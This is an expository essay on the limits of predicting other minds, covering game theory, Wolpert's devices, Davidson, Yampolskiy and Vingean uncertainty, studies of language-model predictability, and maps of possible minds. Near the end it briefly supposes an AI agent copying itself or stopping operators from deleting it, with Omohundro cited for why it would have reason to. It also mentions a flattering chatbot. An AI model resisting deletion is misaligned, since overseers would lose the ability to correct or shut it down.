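In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) show that ordinary self-interest can be enough to make an agent unpredictable, even if the agent is not contrary. They use matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the coins match; otherwise B wins. If the prize is always a dollar, each player's equilibrium strategy is to choose at random with equal probability. Each can predict the other's probabilities, but not any particular choice.

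In another version, the prize depends on the outcome, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. They play once a day and see each other's choices afterwards.

| A's choice | B's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | B buys A an ice cream cone |
| Tails | Tails | B buys A a milk shake |
| Heads | Tails | A buys B a coke |
| Tails | Heads | A buys B a bag of chips |

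Suppose both players predict well. If A is certain to play heads, B will foresee this and play tails. But A will foresee that too and play tails. No pair of certain choices works, so at least one player must choose at random. A perfectly rational player does this only when both options are exactly equally good.

The slightest change in a player's forecast breaks such a tie. Suppose B values a coke at 1.1 and chips at 0.9, and loses 1 by buying A either prize. She is indifferent only if she puts the chance of A playing heads at exactly 47.5%. She is certain to play heads at 47.4% and tails at 47.6%. Her forecast depends on her initial beliefs and a finite record of past choices, so on any given day it can take only a finite number of values. If people's tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the probability that one of these forecasts produces an exact tie is zero.

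This version assumes that players care only about today's prize. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, and it allows any initial beliefs and any way of learning from past choices. Foster and Young say that a player learns to predict if the average squared error, (1/T) Σ |p_t − q_t|², approaches zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Here p_t is the player's forecast of the opponent's probabilities in round t, and q_t is the opponent's actual probabilities. In games of this type, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. A manuscript of the paper states that some player is badly wrong in almost every round, while the published abstract claims only that this happens a positive fraction of the time.

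The theorem concerns a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their options. The payoffs are then changed slightly at random, once, before play begins. The players must be perfectly rational and learn only from observed choices, so the theorem does not cover players who toss a coin whenever two options are nearly equal, or minds that can read each other's programs.

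Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved a more encouraging result. Rational players learn to predict each other if each begins by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. This condition, known as a "grain of truth", is harder to meet than it sounds. For example, if each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias, each will nearly always have one best choice and make it with certainty. Neither then behaves like a coin, so each player is using a strategy that the other did not consider possible. Under some learning rules, the long-run frequency of heads and tails settles down even though the players keep failing to predict the next round, so an outside observer may do better than the players.

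### Devices that predict each other

Wolpert describes any device that predicts, observes or remembers with two functions, X and Y, of the universe's entire history, u. X(u) is how the device is set up, including which question it must answer, and Y(u) is its yes-or-no answer. A device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" Wolpert does not assume that anyone is rational or learning.

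For every device, there is something it cannot infer. If someone asks it whether its answer to this very question will be "no", both possible answers are wrong. This is the diagonal argument again, with one device as both the predictor and the contrary agent. Faster hardware does not remove the limit, and the limit does not depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. It holds even if someone loads the correct answer into the device beforehand, because the device still cannot give that answer as its conclusion.

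Wolpert also proves that at most one of two devices can infer the other's answers if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose each device has a lamp that lights up for "yes". To infer the other's answer, a device needs one setting for "Is the other lamp on?" and another for "Is the other lamp off?" A correct answer to the "on" question makes the lamps match, and a correct answer to the "off" question makes them differ. Because all settings are compatible, one device can be set to the "on" question while the other is set to the "off" question. For both to answer correctly, the lamps would have to match and differ at the same time, which is impossible.

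The conflict remains even without the requirement of guaranteed answers. If coin tosses decide the settings, the two devices get different questions half the time, and exactly one of them is wrong in those cases, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 75%. The machines that always print 0 and 1 avoid the problem because each predicts the other's digit rather than the other's prediction.

Two devices may be able to infer each other if setting up one restricts how the other can be set up. Wolpert also defines a more demanding ability, which he calls strong inference. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any chosen setup and correctly infer the resulting answer. He proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not their setups are independent. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) repeats this result.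 If A strongly infers B and B strongly infers C, then A also strongly infers C, so C cannot strongly infer A, and the same holds for longer chains.

### Could a mind be impossible to interpret?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we could never recognise a mind so alien that we could not interpret anything it said. He assumes that a system of concepts goes with a language, and asks whether there could be a language we could not translate at all.

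One quick answer is that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is also evidence that it is not speech. Davidson accepts the conclusion but finds this argument unsatisfying, because it makes translatability part of the definition of a language. He bases his own argument partly on how interpretation works. If a friend looks at a ketch, a type of sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, she may have misidentified the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently than we do. To know what she means, we need to know what she believes, and vice versa.

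We know neither what a complete stranger believes nor what their words mean. Davidson thinks we can begin only by assuming that most of what the stranger says is true, and matching each sentence to the circumstances in which the stranger accepts it. He calls this the principle of charity. Interpretation therefore succeeds only by finding a lot of agreement, and if it fails completely, we have no basis for saying what the stranger believes.

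He also considers whether an alien language could be largely true but untranslatable, and replies that we do not understand truth in a language separately from translation. For example, we explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true by saying, in English, that snow is white. An intermediary would not help either. If a Saturnian whose language we could translate claimed to be translating Plutonian, which we could not, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian.

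Davidson's argument is about speakers, so it does not cover every mind in the working sense. Someone could establish by experiment that a robot returning home to recharge was using stored information, without translating anything. At most, the argument shows that we could not recognise a wholly uninterpretable system as having beliefs and concepts like those people express in language.

Nagel rejects any inference from what we can conceive to what exists. Martians might be unable to conceive of human experience, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing definite to conceive. In his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, he accuses Davidson of a form of idealism. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* describes this idealism as the thesis that anything that exists could be conceived of by someone with mental capacities roughly like ours. Nagel compares us with people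 who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old. They can never conceive of some things, and we could be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind.

This is a good objection to the claim that such minds could not exist, but it does not explain how we could identify one. Davidson's more modest conclusion, about what we could judge, can still be true.

Hernández Iglesias makes a different criticism in *Esquemas y rudimentos*. He argues that if we rule out mutually untranslatable languages, we cannot explain how people learn languages or how languages evolve. For example, a child who knows only a few words cannot use them to translate a physics lecture, but may later learn to follow one. Likewise, we might be able to learn a language that we cannot translate into the words we have now. Hernández Iglesias does not defend the idea that truth is relative to a conceptual scheme,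 and thinks Davidson's case against it would be better without the principle of translatability.

Davidson has less trouble with partial failures of translation, because the parts we can translate help us identify the gaps. We might learn an intelligent bat's words for insects, walls and hunger but still be unable to translate its word for how an echo feels.

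## How well can a mind predict a more intelligent one?

Wolpert's limits on prediction hold between any two devices, however capable. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that a difference in intelligence also limits prediction. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals.

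His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes that minds have a single order of intelligence, and it applies only to predictions that people make unaided. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can give the copy the same position and settings and see what it plays. They would predict the program very well without getting any better at chess. If the person and the copy together count as a superintelligent predictor, then the proof does not limit what people can predict with the help of machines.

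The predictions must also arrive in time. A person who needed ten years to work out each of a chess program's moves would choose the same moves but lose every game on the clock. Whether that person is as intelligent as the program depends on whether speed is part of intelligence.

The proof rules out only predicting every decision correctly. A person could predict 99 out of 100 of a superintelligence's decisions without contradiction, because the superintelligence may owe its superiority to the remaining one. Many of a strong chess player's moves, such as recapturing a queen, are easy to guess. Yampolskiy accepts this and says that statistical predictions can still be better than chance.

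Someone who could not have predicted a decision may still be able to check it. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 89 and 97 work takes only a moment. Similarly, a chess player who missed a winning combination can often follow it once someone points it out.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* extends the argument to gradual improvements. According to this essay, more intelligent agents have better models of their surroundings, and predicting an agent requires capturing its model. Prediction should therefore become steadily harder as agents improve, and eventually impossible. A less intelligent predictor might compensate by being faster or simpler, but the essay argues that more intelligent agents have probably been under more pressure to be fast and simple themselves.

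But improvement can also make an agent easier to predict. A pupil who has mastered long division always gives the right answer, so anyone with a calculator can predict what she will write. A pupil who makes mistakes is harder to predict, because the predictor also has to know which mistakes he makes. Improvement makes an agent less predictable mainly when the predictor doesn't know the right answer, or when there are many good answers.

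### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes a predictor's beliefs. The usual formula is S = Σ P(h|d) log₂(P(h|d)/P(h)), where d is the observation and the sum is over the predictor's hypotheses, h. Suppose you think an opponent is equally likely to be a beginner or a master, and one of her moves makes you 90% sure she is a master. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

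If you are certain that a coin is fair, you can't predict the next toss, but the result doesn't change your beliefs about the coin, so the surprise is zero. This fits Yampolskiy's aim of distinguishing the unpredictability of intelligence from noise. It also means that surprise can fade while prediction gets no better. After losing to a chess program a hundred times, you know how strong it is and its moves hardly change your opinion of it, but you still can't predict them.

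He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. That can't be right in general, because the difference stays the same from the first game to the hundredth, while surprise falls as the observer learns about the player. Applying the formula to hypotheses about the next move, instead of hypotheses about the player, doesn't help, because a player who picks at random among 20 legal moves would then produce about 4.3 bits of surprise every turn without being intelligent.

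### Deep Blue and the final score

The writer Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, generalizes this idea to claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

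The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If its programmers could have foreseen all its moves, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. Arbital adds the condition "without machine aid". People could in principle work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper, as one reader objects, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone who took one second over each position would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play.

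Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and could reasonably expect it to beat nearly everyone. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term to mean that, as an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its next action but more sure of the outcome it will reach.

Someone can know more about the end of a game than about the moves that lead to it. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On every turn, you estimate the probability of each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is then the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

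If Deep Blue makes a move you thought was poor, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to do worse than before, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a mistake. Your forecast of Deep Blue's moves therefore leaves out your knowledge that it chooses moves because they help it win.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on this confidence. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

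E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. A gap of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a gap of 800 points raises it to 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. That could mean 98 wins and two draws in 100 games.

The formula uses only ratings, which come from the results of earlier games, so it gives no information about the next move. Suppose the weaker player has a 90% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, independently of the other guesses. The chance of guessing all 40 of the stronger player's moves in a 40-move game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. The weaker player can therefore be almost certain of the result but is very unlikely to predict every move.

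### Away from the chessboard

The forecast of 0.99 depends on knowing that the stronger player is trying to win. If a program 800 points above you is equally likely to be trying to win or trying to lose, and is equally good at both, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5, the same as for a player of your own strength. Greater ability makes outcomes more predictable only if you know the goal, and the CoinRun agents show how easy it is to be wrong about the goal.

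Predicting the outcome also depends on knowing the agent's options. Another Arbital article, *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easily contained in the wider world, where the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

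In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy can force at least a draw, however intelligent their opponent. But Yudkowsky points out that every game takes place inside the real world. He imagines a program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. A forecast based on the rules of the game would not include this.

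An agent can also know facts that we don't. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. This is strong cognitive uncontainability, and it makes solutions harder to check as well as to predict. A chess player can check an unexpected combination because she knows all the rules, but the 11th-century householder lacks the physics to check the sketch.

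We can still make some predictions about a more intelligent mind when its options are open-ended and its goal is unknown. Well-established laws of nature still apply, so even a superintelligence presumably can't turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Arbital also gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Omohundro uses the same reasoning to argue that agents with different final goals will often want the same resources. These predictions are much vaguer than a forecast of the score in a chess match.

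### Teaching grandmasters to think like AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) tested whether people could learn some of its chess knowledge. They searched its internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another AI and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

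Four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of these positions. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for the same positions. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores show how well the players could predict AlphaZero. These counts correspond to the percentages in the paper:

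| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the fourth player improved by only one position and the second set of positions may have been easier. A comparison group that saw no analysis from AlphaZero would have helped to rule out the second problem. The players still missed more than half of the moves after the lesson, although the researchers had chosen complex positions, and ordinary moves would presumably be easier to predict.

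The players' comments are better evidence that people can check moves they did not find. In one position, AlphaZero's line began with a bishop attack to provoke a pawn move that would weaken Black's defences, then retreated the bishop to a natural square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop to that square immediately, but after seeing the analysis called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained what it achieved. In the final stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

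### Do better language models become harder to predict?

Researchers have recently tried to predict which tasks a language model will pass. They often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen task the model passed had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen task it failed. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A language model rated the demands of each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and also how hard it was to guess the answer. For each of 15 models, the team trained a simple program to predict success from these ratings. Four of the results, for new questions from familiar benchmarks, were:

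| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 |

The weakest model was harder to predict than the strongest. When Zhou and colleagues tested the predictors on benchmarks that were new to the predictors, their average score fell from 0.84 to 0.75. The drop was 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models such as o1 and 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Some of the newer models were therefore harder to predict on unfamiliar benchmarks. The team attributes the overall decline partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

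Other studies also find strong models easier to predict. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates missing benchmark scores from known ones, with smaller errors for higher-scoring models and for reasoning models. An exploratory study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), had language models bet on whether other models would answer questions correctly. The betting models did extremely well when the other models got nearly everything right, but were mediocre at predicting whether current models would succeed on hard questions. A model near the top of a test is easy to predict because one can bet that it will answer correctly.

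A high AUROC can overstate how well a predictor tells hard tasks from easy ones. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) used results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. A predictor that treated every task as equally difficult still got an AUROC of 0.715, because it distinguished strong agents from weak ones, and strong agents succeed more often. When Krsteski and Meyer ranked tasks within a benchmark by difficulty, using only information available before any agent had attempted them, the correlation with the actual ranking was 0.40. The correlation was 0.23 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen.

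*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory, the method behind Epoch's index, with separate abilities for the model and its harness. Its predictions were better than those of a similar baseline on four programming benchmarks, so the method had learned something about the tasks. Predicting a particular attempt is harder. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) compares attempts by different models at the same programming problem. Predictions based only on which model made the attempt had an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors that read the agent's steps had 0.60 to 0.61.

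Two studies tested predictions about models newer or stronger than those the predictors had learned from. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines forecasts made about half a year ahead. A method that compared models in pairs still worked for models more capable than any in its reference group, though the size of the errors varied a lot between periods.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for predicting whether extra training on a set of data would make a model more deceptive, more flattering or worse in some other way. The method was fitted to 12 weaker models and tested on five stronger ones with new data, where its AUROC was 0.80. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly, and models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. However, the method relied on GPT-5 to read the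 training data, and one of the five models was GPT-4.1, which is less capable than GPT-5. The study therefore shows that patterns found in weaker models can carry over to stronger ones, but not that a less intelligent mind can predict a more intelligent one. It also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not match what the models do in open conversation.

General ability is also not enough to make a good predictor. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained small models to read one attempt by a reasoning model and predict how often it would repeat its answer. For Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are far more capable, reached only 0.22 and 0.27 from the same text. The small predictor had started as a copy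 of Qwen and learned from many of Qwen's earlier attempts. Its advantage depended partly on practice with the type of problem. In a similar test with another model, correlations on a new type were 0.24 or lower until the predictor had some practice with it.

These results do not show prediction getting steadily worse as models improve. They also do not refute Yampolskiy, whose proof is about predicting actions rather than outcomes such as passing a test. Someone can correctly predict that a model will fix a bug in a program without knowing any of the code it will write. Nearly all the tests have answers that people can check, so the results are a poor guide to tasks where nobody knows what success looks like.

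### Systems without shortcuts

Yampolskiy also cites computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if predicting its later states takes about as much work as running it step by step.

Wolfram's favourite examples are rows of black and white cells that all change at the same time according to a fixed rule. Under one rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and otherwise becomes white. If the row starts with a single black cell, exactly two cells are black after 1,024 steps, one 1,024 places to the left of the start and one 1,024 places to the right. The same pattern holds for every power of two, so these rows can be predicted without working through the steps in between.

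A slightly different rule, Rule 30, appears to have no such shortcut. A cell becomes black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not both. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks partly random, and Wolfram conjectured that one can find its later states only by working through the steps.

Rule 30 is much simpler than a thermostat that learns. If Rule 30 is irreducible, even a superintelligence has no shortcut for predicting it, and anyone with an ordinary computer can find its next thousand rows in a moment. Irreducibility therefore doesn't depend on a difference in intelligence, as Vinge's principle does. Intelligent systems may well be irreducible too, but irreducibility is not a sign of intelligence.

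Irreducibility also doesn't always prevent useful predictions. According to Yampolskiy, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some irreducible processes become predictable, and even reducible, when described more coarsely. One groups the cells into blocks and looks for a simpler rule that the blocks follow, instead of tracking every cell.

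## Can possible minds be placed on a map?

Like a classification, a map of minds is a coarse description. Its maker chooses a few traits as axes, places known systems along them, and looks for clusters and empty regions. Sloman thought that the space of possible minds contains many discontinuities, and a map might reveal them without anyone drawing the boundaries first.

### Circles inside circles

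Yudkowsky's diagram of possible minds is well known, but it has no axes. In the version on Read the Sequences, all humans fit in a tiny dot inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be far more intelligent than we are but would still be people as we understand people. The ellipse sits within the space of posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman might grow into, and that space sits within the space of minds in general. All of these lie within a larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection.

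A diagram like this shows only which groups of minds contain which others, for example that all human minds are possible minds. It can't show how far apart two minds are or how they differ, because position within a ring has no meaning. Yudkowsky draws humanity as a dot because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much from one another. But saying how small the dot is compared with the rest would require a way to measure the whole space, and counting possible minds doesn't provide one.

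The rings are also a matter of choice. In another version, which Yampolskiy quotes, the circle around humanity contains all biological life, and there are no rings for transhumans or posthumans. If engineers emulated a person and made the emulation more intelligent, it would be in the ring next to humanity in the first version, but outside the circle of biological life in the second.

### One axis for every ability

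*On the Way to Intelligence Singularity* (Havel, 2013) gives every conceivable ability its own axis, including abilities that nobody has discovered. Some axes have a numerical scale, some allow only "better" and "worse", and some have just two values, for abilities that a mind either has or lacks.

Nobody could draw this space, and Havel calls it a metaphor, not a mathematical model. He also warns that a mind's distance from the origin, where every ability is at its lowest, does not measure anything real. Suppose someone can read three pages a minute and remember four new names at a party. By Pythagoras's theorem, their distance from the origin is 5. If we count pages per hour instead, the distance is about 180, and the names hardly affect it.

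Havel's partial solution is to compare only minds with similar relative strengths. He can't rank someone who is excellent at precise logic but has little imagination against someone with the opposite strengths. One could also rank a mind above another only if it is better on every axis, but this would rarely happen. If ten abilities were unrelated and two minds were equally likely to be ahead on each, the chance that one would be ahead on all ten would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. Language models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated, so one model will beat another on everything more often than that. But in a space with an axis for every conceivable ability, a mind that is worse on even one axis can't be ranked above the other.

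Placing real systems therefore requires a shorter list of axes, and as with capability ladders, someone has to choose it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any way of sorting and weighting all possible goals and environments is arbitrary. Even a very capable language model would do badly if tested on a server in the desert with no power.

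### Maps of shells and minds

Biologists have long placed organisms in a morphospace, a space whose axes are a few chosen traits, and studied the regions left empty. The palaeontologist David Raup introduced a famous example in 1966 for coiled shells. A few numbers determine each shell's shape, so one can draw shells that no animal has ever grown. Lowering the spire step by step turns something like a snail shell into something like a clam shell. *Network morphospace* traces the idea of a morphospace to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who imagined a space of all possible gene combinations and proposed that most would never exist because organisms with them could not survive and reproduce.

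In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to minds. They treat cognition as a capacity to sense, process and act on information, which systems can have to different degrees, and they draw three maps.

| Map | Axes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Systems without neurons | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, organoids (small lab-grown versions of organs) |
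| Neural and artificial agents | Agency, interaction between agents, computational complexity | Ant colonies, humans, robots |
| Human-AI pairs | The AI's cognitive complexity, human control, depth of exchange | People using early chatbots, language models or future brain implants |

A point on one of these maps doesn't show how to build the mind that would belong there. Raup's numbers, by contrast, are enough to draw the exact shell for any point in his space, even an empty one.

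All three maps include hybrids, which combine living and engineered parts. One example is a slime mould that finds a short path through a maze. The mould moves fluid through a network of tubes, and Solé and colleagues measure the effort this takes as ½ Σ (L/D)Q², where L is a tube's length, D is how easily it carries fluid, and Q is the flow through it. Suppose two routes with the same D connect the same pieces of food, and one is three times as long as the other. The flow takes the least effort when three quarters of it goes along the short route. If the mould then strengthens its busiest tubes, the short route takes even less effort to use and carries more of the flow. On this account, the answer comes from the mould's growth and the experimenter's maze together, rather than from the mould representing the problem and calculating a solution.

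Other hybrids are groups. When experimenters added robots that gave the same signals as the insects to insect groups, the robots could change the group's decisions even when they were in the minority. The third map covers people and AI systems that work together. Its most tightly connected pairs include what Solé and colleagues call the "humanbot", in which a person depends heavily on an AI and has lost much control over the exchange. One example might be a user who is overattached to a chatbot that constantly agrees with them.

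The main finding about artificial systems is that they cluster at high computational complexity and low agency on the second map. Living things range along the agency axis from minimal organisms to humans. Solé and colleagues point out a large gap along this axis and suggest looking for hybrids to fill it.

### Agency as staying in existence

This finding depends on what agency means. Solé and colleagues define it as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its environment so as to maintain itself as an organised entity. They also give a formula. Let V(x, E) be the system's viability, meaning how far it is from irreversible breakdown when its state is x and its environment's state is E. The system's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. Its expected total viability up to time T is

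J(π) = E_π[∫₀ᵀ V(x(t), E(t)) dt],

and its agency is |∂J/∂π|, the sensitivity of this total to the system's own policy. Agency is therefore high if the system's choices make a large difference to its survival.

Comparing two whole policies shows how this works more easily than taking a derivative. Suppose a bacterium has enough energy for ten hours, and let V be the number of hours it has left. If it swims towards food, it keeps its reserve at ten hours, and J over the next ten hours is 10 × 10 = 100. If it swims at random and finds nothing, its reserve falls steadily to zero, and J is 50. The difference of 50 comes entirely from where it swims.

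A thermostat on a wall lasts about as long whether it heats the room or not, so its agency is close to zero. (It might be a little higher if letting the room freeze would burst a pipe above the thermostat.)

A language-model agent's place on the axis depends on what one counts as the system. If engineers can restart the agent from a saved file, its actions barely affect whether it continues to exist, and it belongs near the thermostat. Solé and colleagues give this reason for the low agency of artificial systems, which people can copy, pause and reset without "intrinsic loss". But suppose the company with 5,000 copies of one agent deletes any copy that makes a serious mistake, along with its notes. A copy's survival, with everything it has learned on the job, then depends on what it does, even though the model's weights are still safe in storage. A change in the company's backup policy could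 thus move the copy along the axis without changing how it works.

The formula would also assign very high agency to a land mine that a sensor triggers, because the mine's response to the sensor completely determines whether it survives. The verbal definition excludes the mine because it does nothing to maintain itself. The formula's use of a derivative causes another problem. If a bacterium's viability depends smoothly on how long it swims before turning, and evolution has found the best duration, the slope there is zero, so the best-adapted bacterium has no agency by this measure. Comparing its policy with random swimming avoids this problem. But V also needs a common unit before one can compare a bacterium's hours of energy with the condition of a thermostat's parts.

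### What does an empty region mean?

Solé and colleagues placed the systems on their map by judgement, relative to one another, rather than by calculating agency. They say that their spaces are "not metric", so distances have no fixed meaning. This makes it hard to say how large a gap is. Suppose four systems have agency scores of 1, 2, 8 and 9. The gap in the middle takes up three quarters of the range. If only the order matters, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the systems just as well, and the middle gap is no wider than the others. Changing the scores in this way doesn't affect claims about order, such as a claim that every language model ranks below every mammal in agency.

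Other researchers might also choose different axes. Rosenbloom (2023) builds an "intelligence space" from a series of definitions of intelligence. Downes, a writer on learning and technology, thinks Solé and colleagues' approach is sound but objects that terms such as "information" and "processing" presuppose that cognition is computation. *Cognition spaces* itself gives two sets of axes for its third map. The main text lists human control as an axis, but the caption lists human cognitive complexity instead. The text also treats the early chatbot ELIZA as an example of low AI complexity, while the caption groups it with systems of moderate complexity.

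A region of a map may be empty because that kind of mind is impossible, because nobody has built it yet, or because nobody has looked for it. Solé and colleagues describe the gaps on their first map as designs that neither evolution nor engineers have produced so far, but later say that the gaps on all three maps reflect "deep constraints and trade-offs". Both explanations could be partly true. But they also say that the region of the third map with high cognitive complexity and rich conversation was largely empty until language models filled it. Someone studying that map in 2010 might have wrongly attributed the gap to a deep constraint.

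*Morphological Evolution*, a study of robot bodies, shows what better evidence would look like. It describes 594,000 bodies that artificial evolution produced, which occupied only 190 positions on a map of segments and branches. None had more than 16 segments or 12 branches. The researchers could check the first generation, which a program had generated at random, and those bodies were already unevenly spread. The generating process therefore favoured some forms from the start, so selection could not be the whole explanation for the missing bodies.

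*The logic of monsters*, on embryo models, makes the general point that we can't establish a bias unless we have some expectation of what would appear in its absence. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* adds that infinitely many forms have never been observed, so asking why one is missing makes sense only if we had some reason to expect it. We have no random first generation of minds to examine. Few customers would pay for a machine that could die, for example, and the artificial systems on the map are those people found useful or interesting enough to build.

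Even a map with accurate distances could mislead someone about which minds are easy to reach. Gerber, who studies morphospaces, notes that the distance between two forms can be a poor guide to whether one can evolve into the other. On most maps of body shape, Sloman's tadpole would be far from the frog it becomes.

### Agency as pursuing tasks

Suppose we define agency by how much better a system's own choices do than random ones across a range of tasks, instead of by survival. This is close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's understanding of general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. The three examples change positions under this definition.

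| System | Effect of its choices on its survival | Effect of its choices on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost none | Large on one task |
| Bacterium | Large | Large on a few tasks |
| Language-model agent | Almost none if engineers can restore it | Large on many tasks |

The language-model agent moves from beside the thermostat to well above the bacterium. Whether it also ranks above a dog depends on the mix of writing and sheep-herding tasks. If the list includes enough office work, the gap between artificial and living systems might close even if no one builds a new system.

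Solé and colleagues could reply that an AI's agency is "derived rather than intrinsic", because people set its objectives. But their formula doesn't take into account where objectives come from, and natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to seek food. They also come close to the broader definition on their third map, where they describe AI collaborators, including language models, as "viable in their own right" because of their substantial repertoires of behaviour.

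Under the task-based definition, the axes for agency and computational complexity would largely duplicate each other, because the AI systems that can do the most tasks also tend to be computationally complex. This would make the map less informative. Survival is a more independent axis. It is also more useful to someone who wants to know what a system would lose if its operators switched it off, while an employer choosing an assistant would care more about tasks.

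AI agents could also gain agency in the original sense. An agent that could copy itself to other computers, or stop its operators from deleting it, would greatly influence its own survival. If Omohundro is right, pursuing almost any task would give it a reason to use that influence. Such an agent could cross the gap in agency without any living parts, although Solé and colleagues see hybrids as perhaps the best way to reach the empty parts of their maps.

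## Do separately built AI systems turn out alike?

A classification can group two systems together simply because whoever made it chose features they share. A similarity that nobody designed would be better evidence that the systems belong to a real kind. If "trained" marks a real division among minds, trained systems from different companies should resemble each other in ways their developers didn't plan. If substrate doesn't matter much, some of these similarities might extend to brains.

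A similarity between two AI systems can have several explanations. The systems may share a common ancestry, as when both learned from the same web pages. They may also have converged, meaning they arrived separately at the same solution because it works well. And some apparent similarity comes from chance or from how researchers measure it.

### Agreement needs a baseline

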